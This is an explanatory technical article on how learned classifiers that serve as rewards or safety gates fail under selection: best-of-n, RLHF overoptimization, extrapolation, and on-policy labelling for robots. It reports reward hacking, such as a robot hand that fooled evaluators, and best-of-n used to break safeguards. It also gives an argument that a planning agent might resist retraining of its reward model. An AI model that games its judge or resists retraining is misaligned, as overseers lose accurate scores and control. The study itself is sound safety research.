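# Reliability of learned classifiers used as training signals or safety gates

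## What a learned classifier knows, and what happens when its inputs are selected

A learned classifier, such as a spam filter, is a model that developers train on labelled examples to tell acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. In AI development, the outputs usually come from another model (a chatbot's answers, a robot's movements, the code that an agent writes), and the classifier judges them because people can't review them all. Some developers turn the classifier's score into a reward, a number that the other model is trained to increase. Others use the classifier as a gate. An output gate allows or blocks a single request or answer, while a release gate uses one or more tests to determine whether a whole model can be released.

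Classifiers used as training signals and those used as safety gates have the same weakness. The outputs they have to classify come from a different population than their labelled examples, because training, selection or determined users favour outputs that score well. A classifier is reliable here if it stays accurate on those selected outputs, and its accuracy on the original examples is only partial evidence of that.

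### From labels to a threshold

*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) describes a supervised learning problem as starting with a distribution over pairs of an input and its label, a loss function that measures how bad each mistake is, and a class of functions to choose from. People label a sample from that distribution. An optimization procedure then adjusts the weights of a neural network until its scores fit the labels with low loss.

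Safety gates are usually trained on yes-or-no labels, but a chatbot's reward model is more often trained on comparisons in which labellers pick the better of two answers. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard method. The reward model gives each answer a single score, r, and training fits the scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). With a two-point lead, an answer has an 88% chance of being preferred. Because the formula uses only the difference between scores, no particular score marks an answer as acceptable.

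Someone has to decide what a classifier's score means by choosing a threshold, the score at which the classifier switches from reject to accept. A false accept is an unacceptable output that the classifier passes, and a false reject is an acceptable output that it blocks (for a gate that looks for harm, engineers call this a false positive). Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 good answers and 1,000 bad ones. At a threshold of 0.5, it passes 40 bad answers and blocks 30 good ones. At 0.8, it passes only 10 bad answers but blocks 120 good ones. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better classifier. In live use, the share of blocked requests that are harmless also depends on how rare harmful requests are.

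Developers estimate these error rates on held-out examples, which are labelled outputs kept out of training. The estimate is an average over the distribution that produced the examples, so it carries almost no information about outputs that the distribution very rarely produces. If a kind of mistake occurs once in a million outputs, a held-out set of 10,000 has a 99% chance of containing no instance of it.

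A classifier's accuracy also doesn't determine its decision boundary, the surface in the space of inputs on which the classifier is exactly undecided. *Measuring training variability from stochastic optimization using robust nonparametric testing* (2024) illustrates this with two equally accurate decision boundaries that give the same test point different labels. The two models disagree on the inputs that lie between their boundaries. *Understanding Deep Learning via Decision Boundary* (2022) measures this disagreement by training the same network repeatedly and counting the share of inputs that two of the resulting models label differently. Two yes-or-no classifiers that are each 99% accurate can disagree on at most 2% of the inputs they were tested on, but this limit doesn't apply to inputs from any other source.

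### What moves the inputs

The policy is the model whose outputs the classifier scores. The proxy score is the score the classifier gives an output, and the true score is the one the output would have received from the people, or under the standard, that the classifier stands in for. Distribution shift is any difference between the inputs a classifier learned from and the inputs it now receives. Some shift happens by itself, as when users take up new topics, but the shift that matters most here is towards inputs with high proxy scores.

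Training is the strongest source of this selection. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method for chatbots, developers maximize the average proxy score r, which comes from a reward model, minus β times the KL divergence between the policy and its starting point. KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved. It is the average, over the new policy's outputs, of the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, and its unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) restates the optimal solution, in which an output's new probability is proportional to its old probability times e^(r/β). If β is 0.5 and one output scores ten points above another, its probability relative to the other rises by a factor of e^20, or about 485 million. The increase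 is the same whether the output earned those points or the reward model awarded them by mistake.

According to Wang and colleagues, the policy drifts into regions where the evaluator had little training data, and where surface features that used to accompany quality (length, an authoritative tone) dominate the score. Past some point, the proxy score keeps rising while the true score falls, which is called overoptimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect using a second reward model in place of human judges.

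Best-of-n selection produces similar results without changing the policy's weights. The developer draws n outputs for a prompt, scores each, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Beirami and colleagues describe it as simple, popular and hard to beat, with good results for n below 1,000. A release gate can also become best-of-n selection, over models instead of outputs, if a developer trains several candidates and ships the one with the best test result. Part of that model's lead may come from error in the test.

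The remaining source of selected inputs is people who look for gaps in the classifier. A user whose request is blocked can rephrase it until a version passes, and Beirami and colleagues note that other researchers have used best-of-n itself as an effective way to break a model's safeguards. This kind of search doesn't require access to the classifier's internals. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) tried a very crude version on a handwritten-digit classifier that its makers had hardened against attack. They moved each test image slightly towards every other test image, within a fixed limit, and asked the classifier for a label each time. This reduced its accuracy to 90.6%, compared with 88.79% under the best attack with full access to the network. A defender also has to make different assumptions about deliberate search than about ordinary drift.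 Zhao points out that a guarantee of robustness may depend on a model of the attacker that natural distribution shift does not imply.

### What "between the training examples" means

People often say that a classifier fills in the gaps between its training examples. The phrase suggests a sheet of paper covered in dots, where a new dot lands among old ones and takes its label from its neighbours. The precise definition uses the convex hull of the training set, which is the set of all weighted averages of training points, with non-negative weights that sum to one. Classifying a new input counts as interpolation if the input lies inside the hull and extrapolation if it lies outside.

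In high dimensions, a new input almost always falls outside the convex hull of the training examples. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) starts from a theorem by Bárány and Füredi about points drawn uniformly from a ball. As the number of dimensions d grows, the chance that a new point falls inside the convex hull of N earlier ones tends to one if N is larger than 2^(d/2)/d, and to zero if N is smaller. At 100 dimensions that threshold is about 11 trillion examples, and a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 dimensions.

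The cause is that the volume of a high-dimensional body concentrates near its edge, as *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) explains. In a ball of 500 dimensions, more than 99% of the volume lies in the outermost 1% of the radius. Almost all sampled points are therefore close to the surface, and each new point lies outside the convex hull of the rest, even without any distribution shift.

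Real images behave the same way. Balestriero and colleagues took the internal features of a trained image network, 512 numbers per image, and tested random subsets of them. With ten features, about 90% of ImageNet test images fell inside the hull of the training images, but with thirty, only 1% did. *Over-parameterization* (2022) likewise reports that all test samples in image classification lie outside the training hull, and that classification needs significant extrapolation even in a 64-dimensional feature space.

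In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) disputes part of this. He used a second network to compress the activity of a network's last hidden layer and found that it occupies a space of few dimensions, in which most test samples lie inside the hull. The disagreement has limited importance because he also concludes that hull membership is probably the wrong criterion, and Balestriero and colleagues had argued that extrapolation does not predict poor performance. Image classifiers get most ordinary test images right whether or not the images lie inside the hull.

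Labels constrain a classifier along the directions in which its training examples varied. In other directions there are no labels to constrain it, so the boundary is whatever the learning procedure happens to produce.

Khoury and Hadfield-Menell ran an experiment that shows this. They placed 1,000 training points on each of two concentric circles, with radii of 1 and 3, and trained a small network to tell the circles apart. The circles lay in a plane at height zero in three-dimensional space, so the network also had to label every point above and below the plane. They sliced the space at heights from −5 to 5 and plotted the labels, averaged over 20 retrainings, for several optimization algorithms and training lengths. The learned boundary extended above and below the plane, where no training data constrained it.

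They kept adding empty dimensions, up to 500, and looked for adversarial examples, small changes to an input that flip its label. The networks became steadily easier to fool as the dimensions increased. With 500 extra dimensions, 93% of the changes pointed almost straight out of the plane, within ten degrees of the directions in which the data did not vary. The network was more than large enough to represent a nearly perfect boundary, so lack of capacity does not explain this. The circles also had enough labels, since a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training point, used the same 2,000 examples and labelled almost all of the networks' adversarial examples correctly. Because the labels were identical, the difference in the empty directions came from the learning procedure. Nearest-neighbour classifiers can also be fooled, and an attack designed for them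 did work on handwritten digits.

Labelling more points near the existing ones covers little of this space. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove an upper bound on the share of the region around the data that lies close to a training point. One of their other test sets consists of two flat squares, 20 units on a side, with 450 training points spaced so that every spot on the squares is within one unit of a training point. By their bound, in 100 dimensions at most 3.5% of the region within one unit of the squares, in any direction, is also within one unit of a training point. In 500 dimensions the limit is 0.7%.

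Measurements on image classifiers are consistent with the two-circle toy example. In *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026) took 100 test images that their networks labelled correctly. For each image, they searched for the nearest boundary, then for the nearest one in a direction at right angles to the first, and so on through some 50 directions. In all of them, the boundary was only marginally farther away than at its nearest point. The training method affected the boundary's distance and shape much more than the network's architecture or test accuracy did. Training on adversarial examples moved the boundary farther from the images and made it flatter. A developer who knows only a classifier's test accuracy therefore knows little about where its boundary lies.

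A small distance between images has no exact counterpart in text. A text classifier's judgments should still depend on the learning procedure, as an image classifier's do, because any collection of labelled answers leaves most possible answers unlabelled.

### One bad output in a million

Suppose one in a million of the starting policy's outputs is bad but gets the classifier's highest score, and the classifier is right about all the rest. The classifier is then 99.9999% accurate on the policy's outputs, and few tests would detect the error.

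Now let a developer run best-of-n with n = 1,000,000. If even one of the draws is bad, selection picks it, because it has the top score. The chance that every draw is fine is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, which is about 1/e, or 0.37. So

chance of a bad pick = 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

For the distance moved, researchers long used the formula ln n − (n − 1)/n as if it were the exact KL divergence. Beirami and colleagues proved that it is an upper bound. In their simplest counterexample, a model with two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without end. The bound is nearly exact when each single output is very improbable, as long answers from a language model are. Here it gives

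KL divergence ≤ ln(1,000,000) − 999,999/1,000,000 ≈ 13.8 − 1.0 = 12.8 nats.

| Outputs drawn (n) | Chance that the selected output is bad | KL divergence, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0 nats |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 5.9 nats |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 8.2 nats |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 10.5 nats |
| 1,000,000 | 63% | 12.8 nats |

A classifier can thus have excellent average accuracy and still be wrong about most of the selected outputs. A developer who labels 10,000 outputs of the starting policy will probably find no classifier mistakes, but can expect to find about 13 by labeling 20 of the selected outputs.

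Few developers draw a million samples per prompt, and at n = 1,000 the danger still looks small, although selection has already multiplied the error rate by a thousand. Training is less restricted. Best-of-n spends most of its divergence on favouring high scores in general, whereas a trained policy can raise the probability of the bad outputs alone. Take a policy that produces a bad output half the time and otherwise behaves exactly as before. Half of its outputs come from a group that used to have a probability of one in a million, and the other half from a group that used to have nearly all of it:

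KL divergence = ½ ln(0.5 / 0.000001) + ½ ln(0.5 / 0.999999) ≈ 6.56 − 0.35 = 6.2 nats.

Best-of-n would need about 693,000 draws to fail half the time, which corresponds to a divergence of about 12.4 nats, twice as much. At 6.2 nats, it would draw about 1,360 outputs and pick a bad one roughly once in 740 tries. The same KL divergence is therefore compatible with a policy that almost never fails and with one that fails half the time. KL divergence measures how far a policy has moved, so a developer has to look at the outputs to learn how its behavior changed.

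### How fast the errors thin out

The example puts the classifier's mistake in the worst possible place, at the top of the ranking. Whether real mistakes sit there depends on how quickly large errors become rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats the proxy score as the true score plus an error. It distinguishes light-tailed errors, as in a bell curve, from heavy-tailed ones, whose extremes become rare more slowly than any exponential. It proves that with heavy-tailed errors, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, yet produce outputs no better than the starting policy's. Such a policy very rarely produces an extremely overrated output, whose score raises the average and whose rarity keeps the divergence small.

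Kwa and colleagues also analyse keeping only outputs that score above a threshold t. As t rises, the average true score of these outputs grows without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of quality. If the error is heavy-tailed enough, the average falls back to what it would have been without selection. They add that independence seems not to hold in practice. This weakens the favourable findings more than the unfavourable ones, because the result about small divergences does not assume independence.

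Their measurements are fairly reassuring. They examined the scores that two open reward models gave to 30,000 random strings, and that one of the two gave to 16,000 answers from a chatbot. The distributions mostly looked light-tailed, with one ambiguous case. They then searched directly for strings with high scores. The best one had a log-probability of about −1,340 under the chatbot, compared with −13.8 for a one-in-a-million output. A policy that used the string 1% of the time would add more than 13 nats of KL divergence from the chatbot and gain less than 0.03 points of reward, so no KL-penalized training run would favor it.

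But that string had a surprisal of about ten nats per token over 133 tokens, so no chatbot would plausibly write it. Developers should worry about fluent errors, which a policy already produces now and then. The evidence about those errors comes from the 16,000 sampled answers. A sample of that size has a 1.6% chance of containing a one-in-a-million output.

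## Robots and game players rewarded by a learned judge of success

Some of the simplest cases of a policy exploiting a learned classifier come from robots and video games, where it is easy to see what went wrong. For example, anyone can check whether a robot has put a book on a shelf. In reinforcement learning, a policy improves by trial and error, so every attempt needs a score. Between 2017 and 2019, several groups of researchers trained neural networks to do the scoring, using labels from people. They compared networks trained once with networks that kept learning from the policy's latest behaviour. Collecting new labels on that behaviour, which is called on-policy labelling, worked much better. In all of these cases, the policy's mistakes were tolerable.

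### Labels before training and labels during training

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies to do eight simulated robot tasks and play seven Atari games without access to the usual reward. A person watched two clips of the policy's behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and chose the better one, declared a tie or skipped the pair. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices using the Bradley–Terry formula, scoring each clip as the sum of the rewards predicted for its steps. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes even when one clip is plainly better.

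Contractors made 700 comparisons for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, taking three to five seconds per comparison on average. The robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward. The results for the games were mixed, and with human labels the policy never got past the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. The method also worked for behaviours that had no existing reward. With about 900 comparisons, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that this took less than an hour of a person's time and about 70 hours of simulated experience.

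The timing of the labels mattered a great deal. In the robot tasks, a quarter of the comparisons showed an untrained policy, and the rest arrived during training at a gradually falling rate. In the games, the reward model learned only from the latest 3,000 labels, so that recent behaviour had enough weight.

To test the effect of timing, Christiano and colleagues ran a version with about the same number of labels, all from the start of training. A program supplied the labels by looking up the task's true reward, so human error played no part. The resulting policies did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events over and over.

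The researchers' explanation is that the policy had moved away from the states in the early clips, and the reward model had captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, an untrained player misses most balls, so its clips probably show many lost points and few won ones. A reward model can learn from such clips that missing is bad without learning much about winning. Every label was correct, and the reward model may have predicted the early comparisons well, but the clips it was trained on included no player who could return every ball.

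Choosing which clips to label helped less. Christiano and colleagues trained three reward models and asked people to compare the pairs of clips on which the models disagreed most, but in some tasks this made the results worse. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues found in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) that choosing clips this way did no better than picking them at random.

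Their experiments also showed a limit of on-policy labelling, which can only teach the reward model about situations the policy reaches. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, two games that require a lot of exploration, policies trained on comparisons alone made no progress, even with up to 6,800 labels. Demonstrations by a human player helped in Montezuma's Revenge by giving the policy a better starting point. In Private Eye, training on comparisons made a policy that had started by imitating the demonstrations much worse. The researchers fixed this by adding automatic labels that ranked clips of the human player above clips of the early policy, which gave the reward model the examples of good play that it needed and the policy wasn't producing.

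### How a success classifier goes wrong

For many robot tasks, people can label single images instead of comparing clips. Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, points out that other robotics researchers had installed special equipment to measure success, such as thermal cameras for tracking liquids, and that a new task could require new equipment. A classifier instead needs only pictures of the finished task, such as a set table, and pictures of anything else. Its estimated probability of success serves as the reward.

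This can fail as follows:

1. The developer trains the classifier on images of success and images of failure. In a simple version, the failures come from a robot that moves at random.
2. The policy tries new movements and reaches states that resemble neither set of images.
3. The classifier still gives each of these states a score, and a few of them happen to score as successes.
4. Training makes the actions that led to those states more likely. The policy returns to them more often and finds similar states that score even higher.
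5. The classifier stays the same, so nothing corrects its mistake.

Singh shows a recording of a robot meant to push a green object onto a red marker. The robot moves its arm oddly and the classifier's estimated probability of success rises to 1.0, but the object is not on the marker. None of the failure images had shown the arm moving this way. To prevent such mistakes in advance, the user would have to supply failures from every part of the space the robot could reach.

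### Using the policy's own states as failures

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, removed the need for examples of failure, so the user provides only examples of success. After each round of attempts, the classifier learns to tell these examples from the states the policy has just visited, and the policy then trains on the updated scores. If the policy finds a state that wrongly scores as a success, that state becomes a training example of failure in the next round.

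This also mislabels real successes, since every state that the policy reaches counts as a failure. The method still works because real successes appear under both labels. With equal numbers of success examples and policy states, an optimal classifier gives a state the score D = p/(p + q), where p is the state's share of the success examples and q is its share of the policy's states. An odd arm position that makes up 20% of the policy's states and none of the success examples scores 0, while a real success that is equally common in both sets scores 0.5. The reward is log D − log(1 − D), so it is zero for the real success and falls without limit as D approaches 0.

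If training goes perfectly, the classifier eventually gives a score of 0.5 to everything the policy does. Its scores are useful for guiding the policy at that moment, but a score of 0.5 no longer means that an attempt has an even chance of being a success. A developer using the same classifier as a gate would have to recalibrate it on properly labelled examples.

Fu and colleagues compared this method with a classifier trained once, on success examples and states visited by a random policy. They also trained policies on a true success signal, which was 1 inside the goal region and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance to the goal over five runs for the version of the task in which the policy must reach the goal at least once.

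| Task | Success examples | Classifier trained once | Classifier retrained on the policy's states | True success signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Walking a four-legged robot to a goal | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing an object with a robot arm | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

The walking robot started 3 metres from its goal, and with the fixed classifier it ended up farther away than that on average. Retraining the classifier made a large difference in the walking and pushing tasks. In the maze, results varied too much for five runs to establish a difference. In the pushing task, the retrained classifier even worked better than the true signal. The true signal is zero until the object reaches the goal, but a learned score can rise as the object gets closer, so the policy has something to improve on from the beginning.

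### Asking about the highest scores

According to Singh, retraining on the policy's states takes thousands of success examples, which is a lot for a user to provide for a task like putting a book on a shelf. The research paper behind his account, *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), reduced the number to 80 by also having the robot occasionally show the user the highest-scoring image from its recent experience and ask whether the task is complete.

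As in the one-in-a-million example, labeling the highest-scoring outputs reveals far more of the harmful mistakes than labeling random ones. If the user answers "no", the classifier gets a training example of a mistake that the policy was already exploiting or about to exploit, and if the user answers "yes", it gets another example of success that resembles the robot's own results.

The researchers tested this on a physical robot arm with three tasks: pushing a mug onto a coaster, draping a cloth over a box, and putting a book into an empty slot on a shelf. They used 25, 50 or 75 questions, depending on the task, in addition to the 80 initial images. The mug task took 25 questions and slightly over an hour of practice, and the other two took less than four hours each. The robot succeeded in all ten test trials of every task with the combined method and failed in all of them with a fixed classifier.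 Using only one of the two remedies gave results in between.

The gap between 0% and 100% is convincing even with ten trials per task. The 100% is less precise than it looks, though, because a robot that succeeds 75% of the time still has about a one in 18 chance of succeeding ten times in a row. A 75% success rate would be fine for a robot that shelves books, since someone can pick up the ones it drops.

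### When one mistake is too many

Fresh labels are only as accurate as the judgments of the people who give them. OpenAI describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Human evaluators approved of this behavior, and the reward model correctly predicted their judgments, so more labels of the same kind would have reinforced it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped people judge depth.

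Even perfect labels arrive after the behaviour they describe. One argument in AI alignment research is that this delay could be fatal if the agent can plan. The argument assumes, in developers' favour, that people's judgments are always right, that the reward model keeps learning alongside the policy, and that the agent pursues only a high score from the reward model. It also assumes, less favourably, that the reward model is badly wrong about some situations unlike any in its training data, and that the agent can work out the consequences of actions it has never tried.

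An agent that plans using a learned reward model can search for high-scoring situations while planning, without producing any behaviour for people to label. Researchers have done a similar search on image classifiers by adjusting a picture until it gets the highest possible score for "dog", and the result doesn't look like a photograph of a dog. If the agent finds an equally strange situation with an extreme score, it may carry out the whole plan on the first attempt. Labelling the outcome afterwards can correct the reward model but can't undo the damage. The agent may also foresee that people would retrain the reward model and that this would lower its reward as measured by the current model, which would give it a reason to stop them.

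It is much less clear that agents without this kind of planning pose a fundamental problem. They have to find an error in the judge by chance before they can exploit it, and they usually reach the worst version of it through milder ones that people can label. The agents in the experiments above learned by trial and error, so the success of on-policy labelling there is weak evidence that it would work for agents that plan.

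Much also depends on whether the agent can find the reward model's mistakes without trying them out. An agent that can read the reward model's weights, or use the model to score imagined outcomes, can search for mistakes directly. An agent that has only seen past scores has to guess how the reward model would score an unfamiliar situation, and it may guess wrong in different situations from those the reward model gets wrong. The argument is also weaker if reward models become more robust as they become more capable, but they would have to be robust in every situation the agent can reach, not just against small changes to familiar inputs.

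Developers could penalize the agent for entering unfamiliar situations. Recognizing that a situation is new should be easier than judging how good it is, but it requires another classifier, which the agent would also be rewarded for fooling. The penalty also changes the agent's goal, so the agent may avoid good outcomes because they are unfamiliar, or try to keep the world from changing.

If a single error is unacceptable, people have to judge every action before the agent takes it. The Atari policies trained for 50 million steps, and 5,500 comparisons of 25-step clips covered at most 0.55% of those steps. Covering every step this way would have taken about 1,100 hours per game instead of about six, at four seconds a comparison. Singh points out that labelling every state would mean a person supplies the reward by hand, which is the work the classifier was meant to save.

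Sampling also takes a lot of work when the tolerable error rate is very low. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million clips contain a serious error, a person would have to check about three million random clips and find none. They would have to start again each time training changed the policy.

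## Language models trained against a fixed reward model

The simplest way to train a chatbot on human preferences is to collect comparisons once, fit a reward model to them, and keep that model fixed while the policy trains. Finding where overoptimization begins is harder than noticing that a robot has failed at a physical task, because the differences between answers are small and people would have to compare many answers at every stage of training.

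### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues avoided this expense by using a large reward model, which they called the gold model, in place of people. It had 6 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and came from InstructGPT, an early OpenAI chatbot. They treated its scores as the true scores and proceeded as follows:

1. A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, which had already learned from human demonstrations, wrote answers to a wide range of instructions.
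2. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of these answers. It always preferred the answer with the higher gold score, so the labels contained no random errors.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of the pairs and kept the rest for testing.
4. They optimized the policy against one of the smaller reward models, using either best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the gold model.

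The average true score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. One example in the paper shows answers selected for the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The reward model in this example had only 12 million parameters, and true scores on a single question are more erratic than the averages.

| Answers drawn | Selected answer | Proxy score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|
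| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | A bore hole in rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Selection finds the right answer, the sponge, with ten draws but picks the tornado with a hundred, because the small reward model scores the tornado much higher.

### Where the true score peaks

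Gao and colleagues measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy, because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy's average is zero. Two short formulas then fit the average true score R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·ln d)

The coefficients a and b depend on the reward model and the method. Roughly, a is the rate at which optimization improves the answers, and b determines how quickly the reward model's mistakes cancel the improvement.

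For best-of-n, the slope of the true score curve is a − 2bd, so the score peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b). (A caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.) For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·ln d, so the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), where it equals b times that distance. After the peak, the true score falls, returning to its starting value at twice the peak distance for best-of-n and at about 2.7 times the peak distance for reinforcement learning.

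Gao and colleagues plotted the fitted coefficients as curves without stating their values, so the table below uses invented round numbers. It sets a to 1 and shows the effect of reducing b by a fifth. Because the numbers are invented, only rows for the same method can be compared.

| Method | b | KL divergence at the peak | True score at the peak | KL divergence at which the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
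| Best-of-n | 0.25 | 4.0 nats | 1.00 | 16 nats |
| Best-of-n | 0.20 | 6.3 nats | 1.25 | 25 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.50 | 7.4 nats | 1.36 | 55 nats |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.40 | 20.1 nats | 1.79 | 148 nats |

For best-of-n, 4.0 nats corresponds to about 147 draws per prompt and 6.3 nats to about 1,400. The better reward model supports almost ten times as many draws, but the answers improve by only a quarter. In reinforcement learning, b appears in an exponent, so the same change nearly triples the KL divergence at the peak. A developer whose estimate of b is off by a fifth could stop training much too early or much too late.

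The evidence is stronger for the best-of-n formula than for the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 draws (about 10 nats). They chose the reinforcement learning formula after trying several on the complete data, and that formula can't be right near the starting point because its slope there is infinite.

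*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. With GPT-4's preferences as the true score, the formula fits well, but about equally well as a quadratic in d, the shape Gao and colleagues found for best-of-n. The rise and fall of the true score is therefore better established than the exact shape of the curve.

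In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same score. The two methods looked much more alike when the researchers plotted the true score against the proxy score, though reinforcement learning's true score peaked higher. This agrees with the one-in-a-million example, in which two policies at the same KL divergence failed at very different rates.

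In *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his textbook on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert writes that a larger KL penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL divergence. Gao and colleagues instead found that the penalty raised the proxy score at a given divergence but left the true score unchanged, which widened the gap between the two. In effect, the penalty did no more than ending the training run early would. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may depend on their training settings, and they left the penalty out of their other experiments.

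### Larger reward models and more labels

Larger reward models had higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, the same value of the coefficient a fitted reward models of all sizes, while b fell as the reward model grew. In best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of parameters. A developer can therefore fit the curve on small reward models and predict the peak for a larger one.

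More labels also helped, but the pattern was less clean. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a test loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Four passes over the same 2,000 reduced the loss only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655 and gave a substantially better true score after optimization.

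Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same test loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through more parameters or more labels, and found weak evidence for this. If this is true, test loss on ordinary answers is useful for ranking reward models of the same family trained on labels from the same source. A developer would still have to measure the true score to find where it peaks.

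Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion because it started out better. But its true score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and true scores was nearly the same. Two sizes are not enough to establish a trend, and neither policy could deliberately manipulate the reward model. Gao and colleagues think their formulas may fail for policies that can.

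Random error alone can't explain why the true score falls. In the analysis by Kwa and colleagues, independent noise with light tails reduces the gain from selection but doesn't reverse it. For example, if the noise and the true score follow equally wide bell curves, answers selected for a proxy score two points above average have a true score one point above average. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to distribution shift. For instance, a reward model that has learned to score longer answers higher can lead to answers so long that extra length no longer helps.

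Under this interpretation, fresh labels should reduce b's effect but not the loss from noise. Gao and colleagues calculated the effect of training a new reward model at k equally spaced points along the policy's path. If a and b stay the same each time and the distances add up, the final true score increases by b·d·ln k. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, a policy that moves to d = 2.72 would gain 1.36 against one fixed reward model and 3.24 against four successive ones. They did not test this prediction, and it must fail for very large k because the formula is wrong for very short distances. The predicted improvement is consistent with the success of on-policy labelling with robots and Atari games.

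### The gold model is also a model

The riddle shows a weakness of the whole set-up. The gold model scores the correct answer, the sponge, at 0.48 and the pothole, which selection ended with, at 0.55, so the experiment counts the wrong answer as the better one. It measures only how far a small reward model departs from a large one, so it does not detect cases where the large one departs from what people want.

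In the 2023 version of their paper, Gao and colleagues add that the method gives only a lower bound on overoptimization. The proxy and gold models have the same architecture and probably share some mistakes, and a policy that exploits a shared mistake raises both scores. The underestimate probably grows as the proxy approaches the gold model in size. Part of the apparent advantage of larger reward models could therefore come from their greater resemblance to the gold model.

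Lambert describes an experiment that used preference data directly. The researchers split the data in half, trained one reward model on each half, and optimized a policy against one of them. After about 150,000 training samples, the policy's score kept rising on that reward model but not on the other. The second reward model is again a learned judge, but its labels did not come from a larger model.

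An informal experiment on competition mathematics found overoptimization even though the labels and the final test both depended only on whether the final answer was correct. A weak language model wrote many solutions, and the experimenter trained a classifier on about 15,000 pairs of correct and incorrect solutions to tell them apart. The experimenter then used best-of-n on other problems, keeping whichever of n solutions the classifier scored highest. As n increased, the share of correct answers often rose and then fell.

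The experimenter also modified the classifier's score so that it slightly favoured solutions that a much stronger model, or the answer key, marked as worse. This reduced the share of correct answers considerably before the unmodified classifier's score dropped. A developer who monitored only that score would have missed most of the damage. Real reward models are rarely sabotaged in this way, and best-of-n doesn't reproduce the dynamics of training, so the result is weak evidence about how often such damage occurs.

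### How far a policy may move for a given number of labels

Gao and colleagues showed that more labels help but had no formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. The largest possible gain in true score grows roughly as the square root of K or of ln M, whichever is smaller, where K is the KL divergence in nats that the policy may use and M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model.

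They derive this from a simplified model in which the true scores of all possible answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Only a fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. Two limits apply at once:

- A policy within K nats of its starting point can gain at most σ√(2K), even if it uses perfect information about the true scores.
- M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and on average no more than 2pM of them are relevant to the prompt. The comparisons contain no information about other answers, so the policy can't expect to beat the best of the relevant ones. The expected advantage of that best answer is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

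Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a reward model that come close to this ceiling. They conclude that K should grow in proportion to ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the labels' information unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

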